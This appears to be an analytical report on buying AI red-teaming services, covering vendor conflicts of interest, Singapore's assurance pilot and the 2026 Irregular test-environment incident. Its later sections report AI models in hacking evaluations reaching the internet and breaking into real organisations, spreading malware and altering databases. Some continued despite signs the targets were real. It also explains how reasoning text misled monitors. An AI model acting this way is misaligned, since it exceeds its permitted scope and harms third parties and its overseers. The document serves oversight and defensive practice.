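Improving the filter won't remove every weakness. Many of the successful attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues looked like ordinary workplace instructions, such as a note about a company procedure that required deleting a file. A filter that blocked every such note would also block a lot of legitimate work. It is safer to limit what the agent can do with text from strangers, though this may mean giving up some of the features that made the agent attractive.

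A company that sells guardrails has a reason not to dwell on the risk that remains after a customer has switched everything on. One would expect its marketing to promise complete protection and its reports to barely cover that remaining risk. Palo Alto made such a promise when it announced the completed purchase of Protect AI under a headline about "comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle."

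But sellers also admit that guardrails have limits. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* warns that relying on guardrails alone creates a false sense of security and that prompt injections can get past safeguards within minutes. In its model card for *Prompt Guard 86M*, an earlier version of the filter that Nasr and colleagues broke, Meta acknowledges that the model is not immune to adaptive attacks. Protect AI says in its own model card that its detector works only in English and doesn't detect jailbreaks.

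Meta's admission is more convincing because Meta gives the filter away. Palo Alto's warning is true, but it is also an argument for buying a whole platform instead of a single filter. Palo Alto would risk more by publishing how often skilled outsiders still get through with all its protections running. The available evidence suggests vendors are fairly open about the limits of guardrails in general but less open about how their own products fail.

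### The case for buying both from one company

Vendors have a good argument that attacking and defending belong together. Someone who knows how attacks work can build better filters, and each successful attack is an example to train on. Nasr and colleagues give this view some support. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it, arguing that its designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

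Customers also want help fixing the flaws that testing finds. An insurer can do little with a list of 50 successful attacks if its staff don't know how to stop them, and a report that names the setting to change may save weeks. Eric Moore of Leidos, a technology contractor for the American government, praised the Protect AI purchase because it lets organisations rely on "a single vendor" for testing and protection. Leidos was a partner of both companies in the deal, so it isn't neutral, but its reasoning is plausible for any organisation that must vet each new supplier.

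Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* argues that large customers will often choose a security company they already use, even if a specialist has the better product. A bank that uses Cisco throughout can add AI security when it renews its contract, without another legal review. This saves the bank money, but it also lets a vendor win the testing work without being good at testing.

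The vendors' case is strongest for finding and fixing common problems, but it does not extend to proving that the fix works. If a company trains its guardrail on its best attacks, the guardrail will block them, and the score will be a poor measure of protection against attacks the company hasn't thought of.

### What the accounting rules suggest

American law restricts a similar combination in accounting. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors of listed companies from selling them most kinds of consulting. For instance, an auditor may not design a client's financial systems and then check the figures they produce. It may still sell the client tax services if the client's audit committee agrees,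 and consulting to companies it doesn't audit.

Researchers have not agreed on whether selling other services to audit clients harmed audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies which paid their auditors relatively more for other services showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew found in 2003 that this result depended on the measure of manipulation. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between fees for other services and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found no clear link between fees for designing financial systems and later corrections to companies' accounts, and found that companies that paid more for tax services had fewer corrections.

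All of these are correlations among companies that chose what to buy, so none of them settles whether consulting harms audits. The tax result fits the vendors' argument that knowledge gained in one service can improve another. But auditors work under professional standards and can be sued by investors who relied on their opinion. Red-teaming vendors have no comparable standard to meet, so even if consulting did little harm to audits, selling guardrails could do more harm to tests.

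Investors also depend on an audit they did not commission, while the insurer commissions its own test and can take the seller's interest into account. A ban like the American one would therefore be hard to justify for tests that a business uses only to improve its product. The case for separation is stronger when the business shows the result to a regulator or its own customers, who don't know what else the tester sold the business.

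### Having a second firm attack the guardrail

A buyer can get much of the benefit of separation without a ban. The insurer might use Palo Alto's tool to find weaknesses and its guardrail to block them, then hire another firm to attack the guardrail with methods Palo Alto hasn't seen. The second firm should not sell a rival guardrail. It should be free to change its approach after each failed attack, and it should keep its attacks private until the test is over.

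Suppose Palo Alto's tool finds 100 attacks that work on the unprotected assistant, and the guardrail blocks 97 of them. The second firm finds 100 new attacks that work without the guardrail, and 45 still work, unchanged or modified, after the insurer turns it on. These numbers are invented, but a gap that large would be far too big to be due to chance. It would mean the 97% mostly measured how well the guardrail handled attacks its maker already knew.

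The insurer should also run a few thousand of its customers' ordinary messages through the guardrail, because a filter can block nearly every attack by blocking too many legitimate messages as well. For each serious finding, it can ask both firms how they would fix the problem if no guardrail were for sale. If 45 attacks still get through, the answer will probably be to stop letting the assistant approve payments.

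## Singapore's assurance pilot: judging the quality of paid testers

An insurer that hires a second firm to attack its guardrail still has to judge whether that firm is any good. A government-backed project in Singapore shows in unusual detail what paid testers do. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that run AI applications (deployers) with specialist testing firms.

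The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists 17 deployers and 16 testers, one of which only gave advice. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, Britain and the United States. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to be independent of whoever built or ran it. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, because they wanted to learn how testers design and carry out their work.

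Only 7 of the 17 tests included red teaming. Most deployers worried more about inaccurate answers than about attackers, so testers also simulated ordinary users or wrote questions for the specific application. Most tests used a few hundred test cases. Many took the deployer and tester 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

### Two testers at Changi Airport

AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, answers travellers' questions about check-in, shops and transport. PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, used an automated tool to try to make it produce harmful content in six categories, including disinformation, hate and illegal activities. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the tool sent about 27,000 attack prompts to a copy of the chatbot. A language model graded the replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information,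 and PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack.

PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps its tool needed to get a bad reply. This gave the airport some idea of how much effort an attacker would need, but the industry has no accepted threshold for a public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with plain models from its leaderboard, but the comparison is rough because AskMax has its own filters and knowledge base. The firm built the tool largely for testing models, so the tool may have missed weaknesses in the rest of the airport's system.

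Halfway through the pilot, PRISM Eval upgraded its platform, and the scripts that connected it to the chatbot stopped working. The team adjusted the scripts and ran the remaining categories through the new version. Differences between categories could therefore partly reflect the upgrade.

Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated travellers instead of attackers. It ran about 100 conversations on each topic and looked for made-up facts, toxic language and needless refusals. Its grader for made-up facts split each reply into claims and checked each one against the airport's knowledge base. This is more reliable than asking a model whether a reply seems right, but it can't catch errors in the knowledge base. Guardrails AI revised its graders over three or four rounds until their results matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport, and then had people check a sample from every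 topic. This tuning fits the graders to the customer's needs, but also gives the customer a say in what counts as a failure.

### A scam checker and a Malaysian chatbot

CheckMate is a volunteer group whose WhatsApp service tells people whether a message is a scam. An AI agent searches the web and checks links before it gives a verdict. CheckMate feared that scammers could trick the agent into calling a scam genuine by making small changes to the message. Its tester, the British firm Advai, started with 450 prompts, mostly from public benchmarks. The AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) reports that Advai then used 386 prompts written by its experts and 380 variations of them generated by a language model. Software read the agent's verdict on each message, a language model checked for harmful content, and people reviewed the results.

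Advai concluded that the service resisted many kinds of attack. It attributed much of this resistance to the design, which handles one message at a time and reviews both inputs and outputs. A scammer also has to fool both the agent and the recipient, so an attack that makes a message look absurd to a person does little harm. The benchmarks were a poor guide to overall robustness. Human evaluation took 115 of Advai's 137 recorded hours, which helps explain why cheaper tests rely so heavily on software.

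Fourtitude, a Malaysian technology company, had a narrower test done on Assure.ai, its customer-service chatbot for large companies and government agencies. It worried that a model trained abroad might give replies that offended racial or religious groups. It gave its tester, AIDX, 68 prompts on these subjects, and AIDX applied ten attack methods to each, making 680 attacks. Fourtitude's prompts supplied local knowledge that AIDX found hard to get elsewhere. But a test that starts from the customer's list is unlikely to find a sensitive subject the customer has overlooked.

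The grading had a more serious gap. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), software scored every reply, and experts reviewed only high-risk replies with low safety scores. The experts could therefore remove false alarms but could not catch an offensive reply that the software had passed. AIDX found its attack success rate hard to interpret without a baseline, so it ran the same attacks on the underlying model. It found the finished application safer, but the published chart shows "disguised" results, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

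### Lessons and limits of the pilot

Testers had the most trouble with test data. Finding or writing realistic examples was a major challenge in 13 of the 17 cases. Another lesson was to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. At Changi General Hospital, a system summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. The tester, Softserve, checked the facts the system had extracted, then checked what the medical guidelines would recommend based on those facts. Checking each step helps to locate errors and guards against misleading averages, since an otherwise complete colonoscopy summary can be useless if it gives the wrong number of polyps.

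The participants supplied much of the evidence, and each had reasons to describe the exercise as a success. Deployers could show that they took care, and testers could show potential customers a finished job. In the official case study on Changi Airport, Guardrails AI's staff appear as "our internal reviewers". Another passage begins "We needed", and Guardrails AI (2025) later published nearly the same passage on its own website with "Changi Airport" instead of "We". The foundation also took account of testers' worries about revealing their methods when it drafted the main report.

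None of the three case studies gives a usable failure rate, so the pilot is good evidence of how testers work and what obstacles they face, but weak evidence of how many weaknesses they find.

### The sandbox and accreditation

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, started on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers, and each deployer chooses one through commercial discussions. The two sides have three months to finish the test and write a case study. Under the rules in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay confidential unless the participants ask to share them with a regulator. Regulators may observe, but a participant can refuse their involvement.

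The tested company still chooses its tester, though IMDA and the foundation planned to pay part of any fee. They also accept that testers, particularly those that have already done a free test, may use the sandbox to win paid work. This is a reasonable way to start a young market, but a tester hoping for a contract has little reason to embarrass the company it tests.

Participants in the pilot had asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. In January 2026 IMDA published version 1.0 of its voluntary testing guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws partly on the pilot. In April Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

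Participants had also asked for accreditation. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that on 14 October IMDA announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, along with a guide to testing AI agents. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes checks on a firm's technical competence, finances, staffing and track record. Accreditation lasts 12 months and is free, so the foundation doesn't lose income by turning a firm down. However, it wants to build a local testing industry, and applicants must commit to doing business in Singapore.

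The foundation warns buyers that accreditation covers a defined scope and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe. The published criteria don't require a firm to show what share of a system's weaknesses it can find. Accreditation should help buyers rule out incompetent firms, but it won't identify the best one.

### Questions for a vendor before signing

Two recent guides can help buyers go further. OWASP published a set of vendor criteria in February 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes and other public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* covers automated tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes red teaming, but much of its advice on measurement also applies to red teaming.

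A vendor should first explain who might attack the system and what they would want. The insurer's claims assistant, for example, needs different tests for a fraudster with a forged document than for an employee curious about a colleague's medical claims. If the assistant can take actions, OWASP expects the vendor to test more than the assistant's replies. According to Help Net Security's summary of the criteria, the vendor should check whether an ordinary user can get an agent to use an administrator's tools, and whether an attacker can plant instructions in the agent's memory that persist into later sessions.

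OWASP separates such advanced systems from simple ones, but usd, a German testing firm, objects. Its *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) points out that an apparently simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other systems. The firm also thinks OWASP gives too much space to automated tools. usd sells expert testing, so it has a commercial interest in this second objection, but Advai's experience with benchmarks supports it.

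The buyer also needs to know who will do the work. A vendor can show an old report with the customer's details removed, and the people assigned to the job can explain how they found the most serious weakness it describes. If the chatbot serves Malaysian customers, the buyer should ask who on the team understands Malaysian religious and racial sensitivities.

At CheckMate, Advai's testers refined their attacks once they knew how the agent passed work from one step to the next. The contract should therefore specify what the vendor will see, whether the guardrails will be on, and how closely any test copy matches the live system. Buyers should ask how long the vendor keeps their data and whether it shares any of it with the companies whose models it uses. Testers should attempt actions that could do damage, such as deleting records, only in an isolated copy.

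Rarer failures take more attempts to detect, and buyers should check a vendor's calculation of how many are needed. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. But 10,000 independent prompts have about a 63% chance of producing such a failure at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63). Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

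### What a good test report contains

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare an automated grader's judgments with people's on a representative sample, which has to include replies the grader passed. Suppose the grader in a test like Fourtitude's passes 600 of the 680 replies. If people check a random 100 of those 600 and find 4 offensive ones, the 600 probably contain about 24.

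Another tester should be able to repeat the work from the vendor's records. The network recommends keeping every input, reply and grader's verdict, along with the model version and settings. The vendor should also report how often each attack works over repeated attempts. A tester who rewrites an attack until it works on ten claims has proved that the weakness exists, but should measure the attack's success rate on claims that weren't used in the rewriting.

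The insurer should agree on the price of a retest before it signs. The retest should include new variations of the successful attacks, because a repair may block only the exact wording in the report and little else. The plan at Changi Airport was to run a baseline test, make improvements and then test again.

A report should also list what the vendor did not test. Fourtitude's case study does this well, stating that accuracy and friendliness were priorities but that the pilot tested neither. The report should also include any attack methods the vendor skipped, any problems during the test, such as PRISM Eval's change of platform, and the number of days spent attacking. AIDX's test took about three weeks, but the schedule in its case study adds up to 11 days, with at most 4 spent designing and running tests.

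### Estimating how much the testers missed

A vendor can meet all these conditions and still miss most of the weaknesses. A buyer that hires two vendors can estimate how many weaknesses neither found with capture-recapture, a method biologists devised for counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose vendor A finds 20 weaknesses in the claims assistant, vendor B finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. A found 6 of B's 15, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses, A probably found about 40% of the total as well, which makes the total about 20 / 0.4 = 50. In general, N = a × b / m, where N is the estimated total, a and b are the numbers each vendor found, and m is the number they share. The two vendors together found 29 different weaknesses, so about 21 remain undiscovered.

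This estimate depends on the system staying the same between the two tests, so the insurer should wait for both reports before it repairs anything. It also depends on the vendors not sharing their findings, and on someone recognising when two differently worded findings describe the same flaw. If the insurer's staff overlooked two of the six matches, the estimate would rise from 50 to 75.

The most doubtful assumption is that A's chance of finding a weakness is unrelated to B's. Vendors, like the free attack tools, often draw on the same research, so they tend to find the same weaknesses. If both attack the chat window and neither tests how the assistant approves payments, the formula estimates only the weaknesses reachable through chat. If there are 50 of those and another 30 in payments, the estimate leaves out 30 of the 80.

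The same problem arises when some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. If any competent tester would have found 4 of the 6 shared weaknesses, those 4 can't help estimate how much of the rest the testers covered. Without them, A has 16, B has 11, and they share 2, so the formula gives 88, or 92 with the 4 obvious ones added back.

| Situation | Total weaknesses | Share found by A |
|---|---|---|
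| The two vendors search independently | 50 | 40% |
| Both ignore payments, which hold 30 more | 80 | 25% |
| Four of the shared weaknesses are obvious | 92 | 22% |

The formula will also give too high a total if A specialises in hidden instructions and B in access to data, because they will share few findings. A buyer that wants a good estimate should therefore give both vendors the same brief, while one that mainly wants to find more weaknesses should have them test different areas.

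The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only six matches. Even if every assumption holds, the 95% interval for the total number of weaknesses runs from 33 to about 113, so A may have found anywhere from 18% to 61% of them. That range is too wide for ranking vendors, but the insurer can still conclude that fixing the 29 known weaknesses would probably leave others.

### Planting known weaknesses

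A buyer with only one vendor can plant weaknesses and count how many the vendor finds. The insurer might secretly add 10 flaws to a copy of its assistant, such as a database permission that is too broad or a missing limit on payments. If the vendor finds 7 of the 10, it has probably found about 70% of similar real weaknesses. If it also reports 21 real ones, the estimated total of real weaknesses is 21 / 0.7 = 30.

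The planted flaws must be about as hard to find as the real ones. Engineers tend to plant mistakes they already know about, which a vendor is also likely to test for, so the measured detection rate may be too high. The sample is again small, so finding 7 out of 10 flaws is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Planting also takes staff time, and the insurer must make sure none of the flaws reach the live system.

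Still, customers can plant weaknesses to detect a vendor that stopped early. A vendor that quits after finding the easy flaws might miss eight of ten planted ones, and it would have trouble explaining why.

### Comparing vendors on the same system

The Singapore pilot did not produce a public comparison of commercial vendors. Only two of its 17 deployers had more than one tester. At Changi Airport, PRISM Eval looked mainly for harmful content while Guardrails AI looked mainly for inaccuracy and needless refusals, so even their full results would not show which firm was better.

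Among other public comparisons, Gray Swan's contests rank models, TrueFoundry and Wavestone compare guardrails, and Dreadnode compares scripted attacks with manual ones. None of them measures how many weaknesses rival vendors find when given the same system, brief and budget. A buyer choosing between two vendors would learn more from a short paid trial of both on a copy of its own system.

The AI Verify Foundation could run a larger trial, since it already matches deployers with testers and decides which firms to accredit. It could give several firms the same application with ten planted weaknesses and publish how many each found, without naming the deployer. Some firms would probably refuse to take part unless accreditation required it.

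## Irregular: one vendor's faulty test environment and four AI developers

In 2026 Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, ran hacking tests on machines that should have had no internet connection but did. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used that connection to break into the systems of real organisations.

Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) names Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo as its founders and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. Before releasing a model, these developers want to know how much it could help a criminal hacker. They usually turn off its cyber safeguards for the test to measure everything the model can do.

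Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of information, the flag, in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the tests at issue as among the company's most sophisticated, designed to show whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access confidential data. An assignment typically involves thousands of simulations on at least two models, the one due for release and another for comparison. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete it.

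### The break-ins

Anthropic discovered the problem when news of an accident at OpenAI prompted it to check its own tests. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had run that test itself, not in Irregular's environment, and the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software. Anthropic started its check on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July.

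Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six led to break-ins, the earliest in April. In every case, Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access.

Four of the six runs affected the same company. Irregular had invented a target for the exercise, and the target's name happened to match the domain of a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to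 get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third scenario, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, but could not immediately reach one of the organisations. The other two had not noticed anything.

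In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's planned review of the incidents, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek names Irregular as the testing partner in that case too. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

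Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and found and used credentials to operate it. The Information broke the Meta story in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) adds that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the website's database, and that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its activity. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Google was the last to confirm.

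| Developer | When the tests took place | What its models did | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Broke into outside systems in seven runs | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | Exploited a website and used its credentials | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Took information and changed a database | 5 August |
| Google | May | Reached three companies' systems | 18 September |

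Adding up these cases would overcount the victims, because some cases overlap. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the domain with the matching name, so Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model probably broke into the same site. Irregular says the site lacked several common security practices.

### Different beliefs about the internet connection

Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration", which are different failures. In a misconfiguration, both companies want the machines cut off from the internet, but Irregular sets them up wrongly. A misunderstanding may mean that Irregular intends a machine to have internet access while Anthropic believes it has none.

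There is some evidence of both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding. Irregular writes that it made internet access available unintentionally, and in November Lahav told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests. Irregular also plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers, to prevent misunderstandings. Irregular could catch a misconfiguration by checking its machines against its own design. That check would miss a misunderstanding, because the machines would be set up as Irregular intended. To catch one, Irregular and the customer would have to write down what they expected and compare.

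Either way, Anthropic's prompt included a factual claim about machines that Irregular controlled, and neither company tested it properly. They could have tried to reach an outside website from each machine before the exercise began. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called such precautions "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Irregular was responsible for that layer in these tests, so Anthropic had little protection against its supplier's mistakes.

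### Why nobody noticed for months

Both companies also had records of what the models did. Irregular argues that these records are hard to monitor because a hacking test fills them with suspicious activity. Existing monitoring software flags most of the legitimate attacks in the exercise. The break-ins also usually came late in the runs, often after hundreds of steps.

Judging a model's intentions is difficult, but detecting an open connection is easier. In a test that should be sealed, any successful contact with a public internet address is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do. In August, Anthropic first scanned for signs of this kind, such as public addresses, and left the harder judgments for a second stage.

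Before July, Anthropic's automated reviews generally ran after the tests and covered only a sample of transcripts. A sample can easily miss rare events. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six that Anthropic later found.

Another weakness of using an AI model to review the logs is that the tested model's reasoning can mislead it. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. A vendor whose automated reviewer reads the model's explanations may therefore miss the worst cases.

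Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar accident in July and caught it much sooner. It had deliberately given models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the permitted systems. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The institute knew the connection was open, so it was presumably more likely to watch the traffic.

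### Testing in 48 to 72 hours

Short deadlines make careful checks less likely. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If Irregular had 48 hours for the whole assignment, a 34-hour run would leave 14 hours to set up and check the machines, grade the results and write the report. Irregular can run many simulations at once, but that doesn't shorten any single run. EconoTimes reported that Lahav cited time pressure as part of the explanation.

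Irregular does not say who sets the deadlines. Developers probably do, since they choose when to release a model and want results before then. A vendor that asks for two weeks may lose the work to one that accepts three days. Developers can allow more time, however. OpenAI describes a review of its gpt-oss models in which outsiders spent several weeks examining its methods and results, although that work differed from running thousands of attacks.

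The deadline also endangers people who have no say in it. The developer gains from an early release and the vendor from a quick job, but the owner of a website that could be hit because of its name has no contract with either. Customers who care mainly about their own risks can't be relied on to demand enough containment.

### Irregular's defence

Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, because real attackers use it. A model that can't download a tool or look up a known flaw may seem less dangerous than it is, and the developer may then release it with weak safeguards. Anthropic accepts that some tests need a connection, and the British institute allowed one for the same reason. But this argument justifies only access that the tester grants deliberately and monitors, not an open connection in a test where the model was told there was none.

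Irregular also points out that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's original figures give a rate of about 1 in 23,500, though not all the runs it reviewed were necessarily Irregular's. These rates are low, but Irregular runs many simulations. At 1 in 10,000, an assignment with 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of at least one break-in, and ten such assignments have a 99% chance. These figures assume the runs were independent and equally risky, which they were not. The scenario with the matching company name was probably far more dangerous than average.

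The rate also counts only runs that ended in a known break-in. The open connection may have been present in many more runs where the model never used it, and checking the machine once during any of those runs would have revealed it.

Irregular also argues that the break-ins reveal little about particular models. It says that most leading models could easily have exploited the site with the matching name, and that the models mainly believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic took a similar view in July, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

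By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it.

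Anthropic's later account is more convincing because it rests on experiments and reflects badly on Anthropic's own product. Constantin sees the affair as more about supplier management than about what models can do. This is right about the common cause but incomplete, because Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

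### One scenario or three

Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and its descriptions support this. The matching name explains the attack by Opus 4.7 but is unrelated to the malicious software in a public repository.

Irregular says it will mainly discuss the case of the matching name, which may mean that a single scenario affected several customers. It doesn't explain how the other two cases happened. A buyer who read only Irregular's post would probably conclude that one badly chosen name caused nearly everything, and that choosing names more carefully would fix much of it. Anthropic's account suggests that the open connection was the more general fault.

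The companies' descriptions of the repair are also incomplete. Lahav said Irregular corrected the setting on the day it learned of the problem, and Irregular's post says it had resolved the issue before Anthropic's announcement. Both statements can be true even though the boundary had already failed once about six months earlier, in the January incident. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of what it had repaired.

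### A vendor that waited for its customers

Irregular published its post in mid-August and said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, out of respect for their own processes. A vendor has good reasons to wait, since it probably has duties of confidentiality and early publicity could expose victims who have not yet secured their systems.

But Google had not yet commented publicly. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company refused to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In September, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. It therefore presumably knew that Google was affected when it declined to answer, and when it wrote that all the relevant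 customers had commented. The same post also refers more cautiously to "some of the relevant parties".

Google's confirmation came 50 days after Anthropic's announcement. During that time, the public had reason to believe that only three developers were involved, and the vendor, which knew about the fourth, was not free, or not willing, to correct this. Developers that pay a vendor can influence when it reports its own mistakes and how its test results reach the public. A contract could prevent this by letting the vendor disclose a safety incident after a fixed period, such as 30 days, without naming the customer.

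### Who was responsible

Irregular controlled the network and chose the fictional name, so it was primarily responsible for keeping the tests contained. The developers supplied models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic also wrote the claim about internet access into its prompt and did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. It has said that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

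This makes sense for a developer because it can withhold a model until it has evidence that the vendor's machines are sealed. The vendor is better placed to check them, but it has less power to delay a test that its customer wants finished in two days.

Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, also treated the developer as accountable. In a letter to Meta, she asked what internal standards governed the test's isolation and whether they were followed, whether Meta staff watched the test live, and when Meta told the victim. She also asked Meta to explain exactly how the setup at Irregular went wrong, which assumes that a customer should understand its supplier's environment in detail.

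Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch, and none of them answered.

### Four rivals with one supplier

Four competing developers had the same problem at about the same time because they bought tests from the same company. The figures below compare two arrangements for four developers. They assume that any vendor has a 10% chance in a given year of making a mistake this serious, a number invented for this example, and that the mistake affects all its customers.

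| | One shared vendor | Four separate vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer has an incident | 10% | 34% |
| Chance that all four do | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Sharing a vendor doesn't increase the average number of developers affected, and it makes a year without any incident more likely. It also means that one discovery can protect all the vendor's customers. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on a Monday, and OpenAI knew by Wednesday. Four separate vendors might have taken much longer to learn from one another, if they had learned at all.

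The disadvantage of sharing a vendor is that all the customers can be wrong at once, about the results of their tests as well as the tests' safety. In two of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude had trouble reaching the intended target. If the target was offline, the model failed for a reason unrelated to its hacking ability, and the test made it look less dangerous than it was. Comparing scores with a rival would not reveal the error if both developers had used the same broken exercise. Irregular does not say in its post whether the fault affected any reported score.

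Developers can't easily spread the work among several vendors, because few organisations can run such tests securely, as the Frontier Model Forum has said, and a new vendor would need access to unreleased models. Anthropic values outside partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. A developer could get some of the benefit of a second vendor by hiring one only to inspect the first vendor's test environment, which would take less work than duplicating all the tests.

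### New rules, a missing white paper and METR's review

Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests, and didn't plan to restore it until it had a new way of containing them. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside tests, including requests for internet access, monitoring and the reporting of incidents. It also said it would continue its partnership with Irregular. Anthropic said in July that it looked forward to working further with Irregular. None of the four developers seems to have announced that it was replacing Irregular.

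Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August under new conditions. It now asks organisations that test such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- Seal the test environment by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that the exercise is solvable.
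- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed. An instruction not to use the internet is better than a claim that there is none.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it goes out of bounds.

These practices address the main failures in the Irregular case. For instance, a model that can't reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere, so checking that the exercise is solvable improves safety as well as accuracy. But the list includes no minimum time for a test. Anthropic wants partners who plan hundreds or thousands of runs to try out the environment "at length" first, which will be hard to fit into 48 hours.

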